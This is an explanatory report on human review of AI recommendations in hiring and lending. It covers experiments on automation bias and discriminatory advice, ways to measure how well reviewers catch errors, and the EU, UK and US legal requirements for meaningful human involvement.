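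The two imperfect AIs differed most clearly in how long recruiters spent on each application. Recruiters took about 11 seconds longer with the weaker AI than with the better one, a gap far too large to attribute to chance, but they did not open significantly more sections of the applications. Those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. "Falling asleep" is therefore a slightly misleading term, because recruiters seem to have worked harder than usual with the weaker AI and about as hard as usual with the better one.

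Dell'Acqua's headline finding, that recruiters judged less accurately with the better AI, has weaker support. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On a 10-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, the difference is only about 0.2 points and is borderline statistically significant.

Popular accounts have made Dell'Acqua's finding sound stronger than it is. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book by Ethan Mollick which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the 85% AI did about two points better than those without AI, a difference too small to show reliably whether the AI helped or hurt.

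Experience seemed to affect how much each AI helped recruiters. The weaker AI mostly benefited those who reported considerable experience in the field, but they gained less than novices did from the practically perfect AI. Experienced recruiters were more willing to rely on their own judgement, which helps when the AI makes many mistakes and hurts when it makes almost none.

Employers cannot tell from a tool's accuracy in the vendor's tests how accurate their own recruiters will be when they use it, though this is not a reason to buy a worse model.

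### What an agreement rate leaves out

An organisation that suspects rubber-stamping will probably start by counting how often reviewers agree with the model. Suppose the model rejects 100 applicants and 10 of the rejections are wrong. A perfect reviewer overturns those 10. A reviewer who overturns 10 at random corrects, on average, one wrong rejection and approves nine people who should have been turned down. Both reviewers agree with the model 90 times, so the count doesn't distinguish between them.

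Even when a reviewer confirms 100 rejections out of 100, the agreement rate doesn't show whether they read every file carefully and found nothing wrong or never opened one.

Two other rates separate good reviewers from bad ones: the share of wrong outputs they overturn, which should be high, and the share of right outputs they overturn, which should be low. A perfect reviewer scores 100% and 0%. A reviewer who overturns 10% of outputs at random scores 10% on both, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the output is right.

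Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from background noise, combines the two rates in one measure, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overturns, and *F* is the share of right outputs the reviewer overturns. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the higher the value, the better the reviewer can tell them apart.

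| Reviewer | Wrong rejections overturned, of 10 | Right rejections overturned, of 90 | Agreement with the model | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 9 | 90% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 90% | 1.95 |
| Bold | 8 | 12 | 80% | 1.95 |

For the cautious reviewer, *H* is 60% and *F* is about 4.4%, so *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.70) = 1.95. The random reviewer agrees with the model as often as the cautious one but has no ability to find errors. The bold reviewer agrees with the model less often than the cautious one but is equally good at telling its correct decisions from its errors.

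The difference between the cautious and the bold reviewer is how much suspicion each needs before acting. A second measure, the criterion, captures this:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The measure of reluctance to override, where higher means more reluctant, is 0.72 for the cautious reviewer and 0.13 for the bold one. The bold reviewer approves two more wrongly rejected applicants than the cautious one, but also wrongly approves eight more. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which these statistics don't measure.

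Both measures assume that a reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. Neither gives a usable number when an override rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as happens with a perfect reviewer or one who never overrides, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly in those cases. It is therefore best to report the two override rates as well as *d′*.

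Dell'Acqua did not report these rates, but his averages allow a rough estimate. For every 100 recommendations from the 85% accurate AI, 15 were wrong. Recruiters overrode about 26 and made about 74 correct decisions, so they must have overturned about half of the wrong recommendations (7 or 8) and about 18 or 19 of the right ones.

By the same calculation, recruiters would have caught about 94% of the 75% AI's mistakes, which is hard to believe when recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Rounded averages are probably too crude for this calculation, and an employer testing its own reviewers should count the overrides directly.

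To measure how often a reviewer catches the AI's errors, a lender or employer has to know which outputs were wrong, and it usually can't observe how rejected applicants would have repaid the loan or done the job. One solution is to mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work, such as a loan file with a deliberately mistyped income or an application from someone whose skills the employer has already tested. These cases should include both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, or the test won't detect a reviewer who examines only one kind of decision. The test also needs many wrong outputs, because with only ten, a single lucky catch raises the reviewer's catch rate by ten percentage points.

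## Whether reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations

A reviewer who reliably catches mistyped incomes may still miss discrimination, because a single file may not reveal it. Suppose a model takes a few points off every Italian applicant's score. The Italians it wrongly rejects are those who would otherwise have narrowly passed, so each has a real weakness that seems to explain the rejection. To correct the pattern, the reviewer has to notice it across many files or know how the model treats nationality, and then judge the applicants without adding a new bias.

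Two large experiments have tested whether people correct discriminatory recommendations from an AI. Working professionals in Europe mostly ignored the recommendations, while members of the public in the United States followed them closely. Neither group reliably removed the AI's bias.

### Bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for a study, half of them in banking and half in human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

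The applicants were real people. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in the same two countries to do two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and solved 61 sums on average. In the other, they decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points that grew to 300, and they chose to repay 108 points on average.

The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to. A recruiter earned four points for each sum the chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. A banker earned whatever the applicant had decided to repay. A hundred points were worth €4.30, so professionals who chose well earned a little extra money.

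The researchers used the task results to train two versions of an AI for each job. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Experts who later discussed the study questioned whether leaving out gender and nationality makes a model fair, since other inputs, such as income, can carry some of the same information.

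Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and about a third of the professionals did so without any AI. Before choosing, each professional stated which characteristics mattered and which type of applicant they preferred. The researchers then showed the AI's preferences in the same format. They warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

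Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair version of the AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The study's abstract describes them as "equally likely" to follow either, which is easy to misread as meaning that they usually followed the AI. In an earlier account, the Centre's own policy unit wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

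Bankers would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendations. Those with the discriminatory AI chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, compared with 120 if they had always followed it. Those with the fair AI received 107 points, compared with a possible 115. Professionals without an AI did about as well as if they had chosen applicants at random.

Following the discriminatory version therefore paid better than following the fair one, so the bonus gave professionals a reason to accept it. Some of its advantage may be artificial, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the professionals later chose from.

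### Which groups gained and lost

The AI had little influence on any one choice, but it still changed which groups the professionals favoured.

| Applicants compared | Without AI | With the fair AI | With the discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women favoured | No clear preference | Choices moved towards men |
| Germans and Italians | Germans favoured | Little change | Italians chosen less often |

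The averages combine groups of professionals whose preferences differed. Without AI, bankers showed no significant preference based on applicants' gender or nationality, and Italian professionals showed none based on applicants' nationality.

The report's summary says that the discriminatory AI created a bias against women, but according to the detailed results, it reduced an existing bias against men and reversed it into a bias against women only among male professionals. The safest conclusion is that the AI shifted choices towards men, and that among male professionals it shifted them far enough to disadvantage women.

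The findings on nationality also conflict. The breakdown by country shows that the discriminatory AI swayed Italian professionals against Italian applicants more than it swayed German professionals, but a later passage reports the opposite. In both passages, Italian applicants lost out overall.

The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals continued to favour German applicants. Reviewers can still consider nationality when the AI ignores it.

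The professionals who used the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than the others rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them about the discrimination and explained how the AI worked. How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI also did not predict how often they had followed it. An employer may learn very little by asking recruiters whether they question the software.

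### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and later held two online workshops with seven of them, all Italian. These conversations suggest why a reviewer might recognise discrimination and still leave it uncorrected.

Several participants said they would follow company policy even if it favoured people with certain characteristics. One German banker asked whose perspective to take, the candidate's or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another participant judged the discriminatory recommendation on practical rather than ethical grounds. Most participants did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

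Participants also thought they could judge an individual case better than the AI. One banker described overriding a recommendation after speaking to a customer and finding them credible. Participants trusted AI to process data but doubted that it could rate an interview, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Bankers in particular asked for feedback on whether following the AI had worked.

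Some reviewers assumed that the AI only added up separate characteristics, and that a person could see how they fit together. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that their display encouraged this belief, because it used LIME, whose simple weights made the AI look simpler than it was.

These are the views of a few volunteers. They make obedience to company policy a plausible explanation, but the professionals failed to correct the AI even though the experiment had no company policy.

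### The University of Washington hiring experiment

In the American experiment, choices followed the AI much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people recruited through Prolific. The choices covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

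For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, included as an attention check. All the candidates were men. The researchers had ChatGPT write the work histories, asked other people to rate them, and kept those with similar ratings. Names and memberships in student or heritage groups signalled race.

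Each participant first chose candidates without AI and then saw three sets of simulated recommendations. One set treated the two groups equally, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured when three language models ranked résumés or reversed its direction. The severely biased set recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other.

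Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose two White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Participants' choices, high-status jobs | Participants' choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% | 54% |
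| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they departed from the AI's choices in 9% to 15% of cases, correcting some of the most obvious discrimination but leaving most of it in place.

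The often-quoted figure of 90% does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were White. A participant who accepted both recommended White candidates still had to choose someone from the other group for the third place.

The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so a participant could use the AI's recommendation to break a tie without passing over a better applicant. The discrimination becomes clear only when many such choices go the same way, and each participant saw a severely biased set just once. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers can follow biased advice without noticing the bias, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept a biased recommendation that was plainly wrong about a candidate.

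### What reduced the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. People taking this test sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in their speed indicate whether they associate race with social status. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training.

Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype. For high-status jobs, that meant choosing Black or Hispanic candidates more often. The overall relationship between task order and job status was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was.

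Taking the test first changed how participants treated high- and low-status jobs, but the analysis found no significant effect on how closely they followed the AI. This does not quite support Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that such tests could make people more resistant to biased AI. The test may simply have made participants think about race before choosing anyone.

Participants who called the recommendations unimportant could still be influenced by them. Severe bias changed these participants' choices by an average of only 4% when it matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. They may have recognised the familiar kind of discrimination and missed the unfamiliar kind. The analysis was exploratory, so this still needs testing. Participants' scores on the association test, stated beliefs about race and hiring experience did not help to predict their choices.

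### Accepting advice that fits a preference

A reviewer might also follow an AI only when it supports what they already believe. A recruiter who thinks women make poor engineers accepts the software's rejection of a woman but looks for reasons to reverse its rejection of a man. Researchers call this selective acceptance, or selective adherence. It differs from automation bias because the recruiter is willing to override the AI but does so unevenly.

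In their 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the discriminatory AI more often when it agreed with them. The data support the first conclusion better than the second.

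The professionals' stated preferences influenced whom they chose about equally in every group, with or without AI. Suppose that one recruiter would choose the woman in 40% of pairs without advice, and another in 60%. An AI that favours men might lower both figures by 5 points, to 35% and 55%, leaving the difference between the recruiters unchanged. If they accepted advice selectively, following it more when it matched their preferences, the first might fall to 30% and the second only to 58%. Gaudeul and colleagues found something closer to the equal shift. The larger effect of the pro-male AI on men is some evidence of selective acceptance, but a person's gender is only a rough guide to their preferences.

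The economist T. A. Khan has argued that accurate, unbiased advice could help a biased person to discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this with a woman whose work would rate 7 for quality and a man whose work would rate 6. The employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. If an AI reports both ratings exactly, the employer hires the man. Without AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5, and hire her. The error helps her only because her true lead is too small to overcome the employer's bias. If she were 3 points better, an error could lose her the job. The experiment found no general sign that AI gave professionals' preferences more weight.

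Evidence from other settings is mixed. In Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, members of the public were more likely to follow advice about teachers when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the effect did not appear. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

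A 2024 German experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Alexandra Sach used hiring recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Wilson and colleagues cite its finding that people relied on the AI less when they noticed its bias. Noticing the bias seems to help, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them it was discriminatory.

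In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. An algorithm gave the workers a risk estimate. The workers could not judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They also showed bias in how they used its estimates.

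Those participants made predictions but did not decide whether to lend. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen asked for both, and found that seeing a risk estimate made participants more cautious about granting government loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. An algorithm can therefore change how much risk people will accept as well as how much risk they see. Later researchers recruited working professionals and varied which group the AI favoured. This separated the AI's influence from people's existing biases more clearly than the earlier loan experiments could.

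### When discretion helped and when it hurt

Field studies measure something different, whether letting people depart from a model leads to better loans or better hires. They disagree.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still choose whom to hire. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer in their jobs. But managers who more often passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one hired workers who left sooner. The researchers concluded that many of these exceptions came from bias or error rather than useful knowledge about the applicant.

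The strongest evidence for letting reviewers use discretion comes from lending. In a field experiment reported in *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta randomly gave some lenders the power to adjust a machine's credit recommendation. Those lenders made better credit decisions than lenders without that power. The small-business loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study also increased profit when they used soft information.

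The findings disagree partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Costello and her colleagues compared lenders with and without discretion, while Hoffman and his colleagues compared managers who used discretion a lot with those who used it little. Both results could hold in one company if allowing overrides helps on average but the people who override the most do harm.

The reviewers' information probably matters too. A lender may know that a customer's payment was late because one large client paid late. A manager who spends half an hour with an applicant for a service job may learn little beyond the test results but still form a strong impression. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw only characteristics that the AI had also considered, so they could have removed its bias but could not have added information it lacked.

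Extra knowledge is useful only if the reviewer has a reason to use it well. The loan officers in Berg and colleagues' study earned bonuses for volume, which gave them a reason to manipulate the data instead. The managers in the hiring study may have favoured people they liked, or cared about something other than how long a worker stayed. The study can't fully separate these motives.

Reviewers also need the authority to act. The German consultants in a relay role could not have corrected a discriminatory rejection even if they had recognized it. Authority alone isn't enough, since the managers who made poor exceptions had ample authority. The Joint Research Centre's interviews also suggest that some people with a formal right to override would not use it against their employer's policy.

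None of these field results shows that discretion reduces discrimination, because longer employment and better credit decisions are compatible with unfair treatment of a group. For example, a loan officer could use private knowledge to approve good applicants who would otherwise be rejected, but look for that knowledge only about customers of the officer's own nationality. There is some field evidence that AI can make people fairer, which is the reverse of reviewers correcting the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues cite work by Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci on recruitment for technology jobs, in which AI helped to close a gender gap, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs.

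### How closely an online task resembles the office

The two main experiments differed in too many ways to show whether professionals resist AI better than the public does. The Europeans saw the AI's preferences, had just stated their own, and earned more for a good choice. The Americans received a fixed $8.65, did not know the study was about bias, and had to choose quickly among similar résumés. Any of these differences could explain why one group mostly ignored the AI and the other mostly followed it.

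The Joint Research Centre's participants were closer to the people who review applications in a bank or personnel office, but their tasks were less like the real work. Five minutes of solving sums stood in for a job, and deciding how much of a small windfall to give back stood in for repaying a loan out of a monthly salary. In interviews, participants asked for a résumé, or for facts such as whether the applicant was married. The American task looked more like everyday screening, but most of the people doing it had little or no experience of hiring.

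A working recruiter may see hundreds of recommendations from the same software, which would make a pattern easier to notice. The recruiter may also be more tired, more worried about contradicting a manager, or, like some of Chan's participants, inclined to skip an explanation that might reveal discrimination. Neither experiment exposed participants to these conditions for long enough to show whether, overall, they make reviewers more or less likely to correct discriminatory recommendations.

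Both experiments also asked people to choose between applicants who were all still under consideration. A reviewer who receives only rejected files has to reopen a decision that the software presents as final, often without seeing who was accepted. If a model rejects a woman but approves a man with a similar file, the reviewer may never see the man's file, so the unequal treatment could go unnoticed.

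## What law and AI companies' terms require of the reviewer

The law usually places duties on the lender or employer rather than on the reviewer personally. The lender or employer must then give its staff the information, time and authority to comply. A recruiter who approves rejections without examining them can therefore put the employer in breach of data protection law, even if the recruiter has not personally broken any rule.

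What an applicant can demand depends on where the case arises and whether it concerns a loan or a job. In Europe, it also depends heavily on whether a person really took part in the decision.

### When a decision stops being automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The article describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), often called the SCHUFA judgment, that it is a prohibition in principle, so applicants do not have to invoke it.

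The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Having an employee confirm each refusal may not exempt a bank from these requirements, and the SCHUFA case shows why. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after the credit bureau Schufa sent a lender negative information about her. She asked Schufa to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. Schufa told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not Schufa, made the actual decisions.

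The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise Schufa would not have to explain its score, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally would not have the information. Many loan consultants also lack this information when a customer asks them for a reason.

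Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, as meaning that a process remains automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. Regulators largely agree, but the court did not have to go that far, because it was deciding whether a score that one company sends to another can count as a decision. It did not specify how much work the bank's own reviewer must do, or attach a percentage to "draws strongly". A bank whose analysts overturn one in five low-score refusals could therefore argue that its decisions draw strongly on the score or that they don't.

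The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the country's version of the GDPR. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Most of the act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

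The UK also dropped the general prohibition on automating significant decisions. An organisation may now automate them if it provides safeguards, but the limits are tighter when it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what it expects of the person involved. ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

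- assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should do this for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checked remain automated. Designing the system does not count either, because the designers finish before anyone applies. The ICO also says a decision stays within the rules on automation when a person only enters the data. Under this test, the relay role at the German bank would leave the decision solely automated, however long the consultant spent with the customer.

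The ICO's recruitment report, on the page *Meaningful human involvement*, includes a case study that resembles the traffic-light system in German lending. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button to reject them.

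The green candidates in the same round did get meaningful human involvement, so two people applying for the same job can have different legal rights. The ICO says employers can either properly involve a person in every candidate's decision or accept that they are automating and provide the safeguards. In its example of a process with meaningful involvement, the recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether each candidate progresses.

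An employer may find it hard to prove that a manager did more than glance. The ICO wants a record of how the person was involved, but a record with only the manager's name and a time would not distinguish the two examples. Notes on what the manager read and why they agreed would be better evidence.

The ICO's criteria are a regulator's interpretation of the law, and they were still a draft when the consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq reported that final guidance would follow that summer and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO has written to 16 organisations that it thought were probably not complying with the rules. *ICO Tells UK Employers* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that they agreed to act on its recommendations, so the letters show the regulator's concern but are not findings against the employers.

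Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has taken a similar position under the EU's rules. A company planned to use a tool to score and rank CVs and told the AEPD that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD replied that the human must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the tool has not already determined, as Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports. The AEPD issued a formal warning about the plan but did not find a breach or impose a penalty.

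According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools, as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

### California's definition

California has a similar test. Its privacy regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, this happens when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

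The law firm Littler notes that employers can take a tool out of these rules entirely by providing such involvement, but doubts that this will always be practical. When commenters called the definition too broad, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that it suited the purposes of the state's privacy law.

California's privacy rules matter more for recruitment than for lending because the state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy statute. That exemption includes much of the data in an ordinary loan application.

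| Question | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes a decision out of the automation rules? | A decision not based solely on automated processing | Meaningful human involvement | A person who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision |
| Does a confirming click suffice? | Probably not, if the reviewer relies strongly on a score | No, in the ICO's draft view | No, if the person did not analyse the output |
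| Does a simple fixed rule count as automation? | It can, if it evaluates the person | Usually not, in the ICO's draft view | It may |

The last row is relevant to employers' knockout questions. Littler warns that in California the rules may cover an algorithm that screens out applicants who lack a required certification. An employer using the same form in London and Los Angeles could therefore have different obligations to the applicants it rejects in each city.

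### What the reviewer must know and be able to change

An applicant rejected automatically may have a right to human review. The ICO calls this human intervention and distinguishes it from human involvement, which happens before the decision. The original decision remains automated even if a person reviews it carefully after a complaint, so an employer that relies on complaints to trigger reviews must still provide all the other safeguards.

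In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says the reviewer should see all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, consider any new evidence from the applicant, and have the authority to change the result. It is not enough for a supervisor to reread the output. For the German customer with a severance payment, the reviewer would have to read proof of the payment and be able to approve the loan.

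Organisations must act on a request for human review within one month, or within three if it is complex. The ICO also suggests tracking how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. This is sensible, but a lack of changes does not prove that reviewers are examining the applications.

In California, a business can be exempt from some consumer rights if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must know how to interpret the output that led to the decision and have the authority to change the decision, according to the law firm Lowenstein.

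For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives consumers a much wider right to human review than Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 18 of the directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The customer has this right even if a risk analyst studied the file for an hour and made the decision, as long as a score contributed to the assessment.

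Under the directive, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A bank whose front-desk staff cannot change an automated rejection will therefore need someone who can. The directive does not guarantee a loan after the review, and it does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

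The EU's AI Act adds requirements for human oversight of AI used in recruitment and in assessing people's creditworthiness, which it classifies as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Employers and lenders must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

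The act names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, judging by the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which the professionals had been warned about the discriminatory AI.

The AI Act also differs from the GDPR in what it covers. Its oversight rules do not require a person to examine every rejection, so an employer could meet them and still make decisions that the GDPR counts as solely automated. The act also does not generally cover software that only applies rules written by people. Some of the lenders in the German interviews use such software, so they may have no duties under the AI Act for a refusal that Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts.

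### The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

An employer that builds a screening tool on a commercial language model also accepts the model provider's usage policy. All three policies mention employment and finance, but their requirements differ.

| Policy version | Decisions covered | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | High-stakes decisions in areas including employment and credit | Review them |
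| Anthropic, September 2025 | Uses including loan approvals, creditworthiness, CV screening and hiring, if the output is consumer-facing | A qualified professional in the field must review them before they are final |
| Google, December 2024 | Automated decisions in areas including employment and finance that materially harm a person's rights | Supervise them |

Anthropic's terms have the strictest wording about the reviewer, who must be a professional in the relevant field. A temporary worker hired to click through results would probably not qualify. The terms also require organisations to disclose that they are using AI, but Anthropic has said that neither requirement applies to business-to-business uses. It isn't obvious whether a score counts as a business-to-business use if only the recruiter sees it and the candidate receives only the rejection.

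OpenAI's policy bans automating lending and hiring decisions "without human review" but does not define review. A recruiter who confirms a batch of rejections without reading the applications could claim to comply, although the ICO would call those decisions solely automated. Google's policy requires only supervision, which might mean monitoring the system as a whole. It also covers only decisions that harm someone, so it does not require companies to examine wrongful approvals.

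These terms are a contract between the AI company and its customer, so a rejected applicant usually cannot enforce them. The AI company can suspend a customer's account for a breach, but it would struggle to detect one. It may see the prompt and the model's answer, but not whether anyone reviewed the application afterwards. None of the three companies is widely reported to have cut off a lender or employer for failing to review such decisions, though they may have done so privately.

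A vendor can also operate between the AI company and the employer. Talenteria, which uses OpenAI's models, can let recruiters replace a match score, but only the employer can make sure that recruiters review it.

### What reason the applicant is owed

In February 2025, the CJEU gave the clearest answer for automated decisions in the EU, in a case against the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what that meant.

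The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and neither would a general description of credit scoring. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

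Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as Schufa did. The court held that a company cannot simply refuse on that ground. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

The UK's new safeguards also require information about the particular decision. The ICO says repeating a privacy notice is not enough. A person refused a loan might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The organisation therefore has to understand the model well enough to find this information, and a page that says "unstable financial situation" would provide far too little of it.

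In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to credit decisions whether a person, a model or both made them. A lender must notify a rejected applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not sufficient.

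The official commentary on the regulation addresses combinations of software and reviewers directly. The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and they must come from the stage that the applicant failed:

- If the scoring model rejected the applicant, the reasons must be factors that the model scored.
- If the applicant passed the model and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must be factors in the file that the officer actually reviewed.
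- If a single fact triggered an automatic refusal, such as an earlier default with the same lender, the lender must disclose that fact.

The notice must give the actual reason for the rejection, which is a stricter requirement than giving a plausible one. Suppose a model rejects an applicant for a short credit history, and an officer confirms the result without reading the application. If the officer later notices high debt and the notice gives that as the reason, the notice is wrong, even if the debt is real and would have worried any banker. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

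In a 2022 circular, the CFPB also said that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender cannot tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form unless that reason is specific and accurate. Both circulars interpreted an existing duty to explain rejections, so that duty remained when the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. A lender should rely on the regulation and the official commentary, which remain in force.

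### Rejected job applicants

Regulation B has no equivalent for employment, and federal law in the United States does not generally require an employer to tell a candidate why they were rejected. If the employer relied on a background report from an outside company, it must give the candidate a copy before acting on it and a notice afterwards, but it does not have to say what in the report counted against them. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB argued that some algorithmic scores for hiring count as such reports, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025.

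Under California's regulations, applicants can ask an employer for information about the logic and outcome of an automated decision. The employer does not have to provide it if a person was properly involved in the decision. Employers that already use automated decision tools have until January 2027 to comply.

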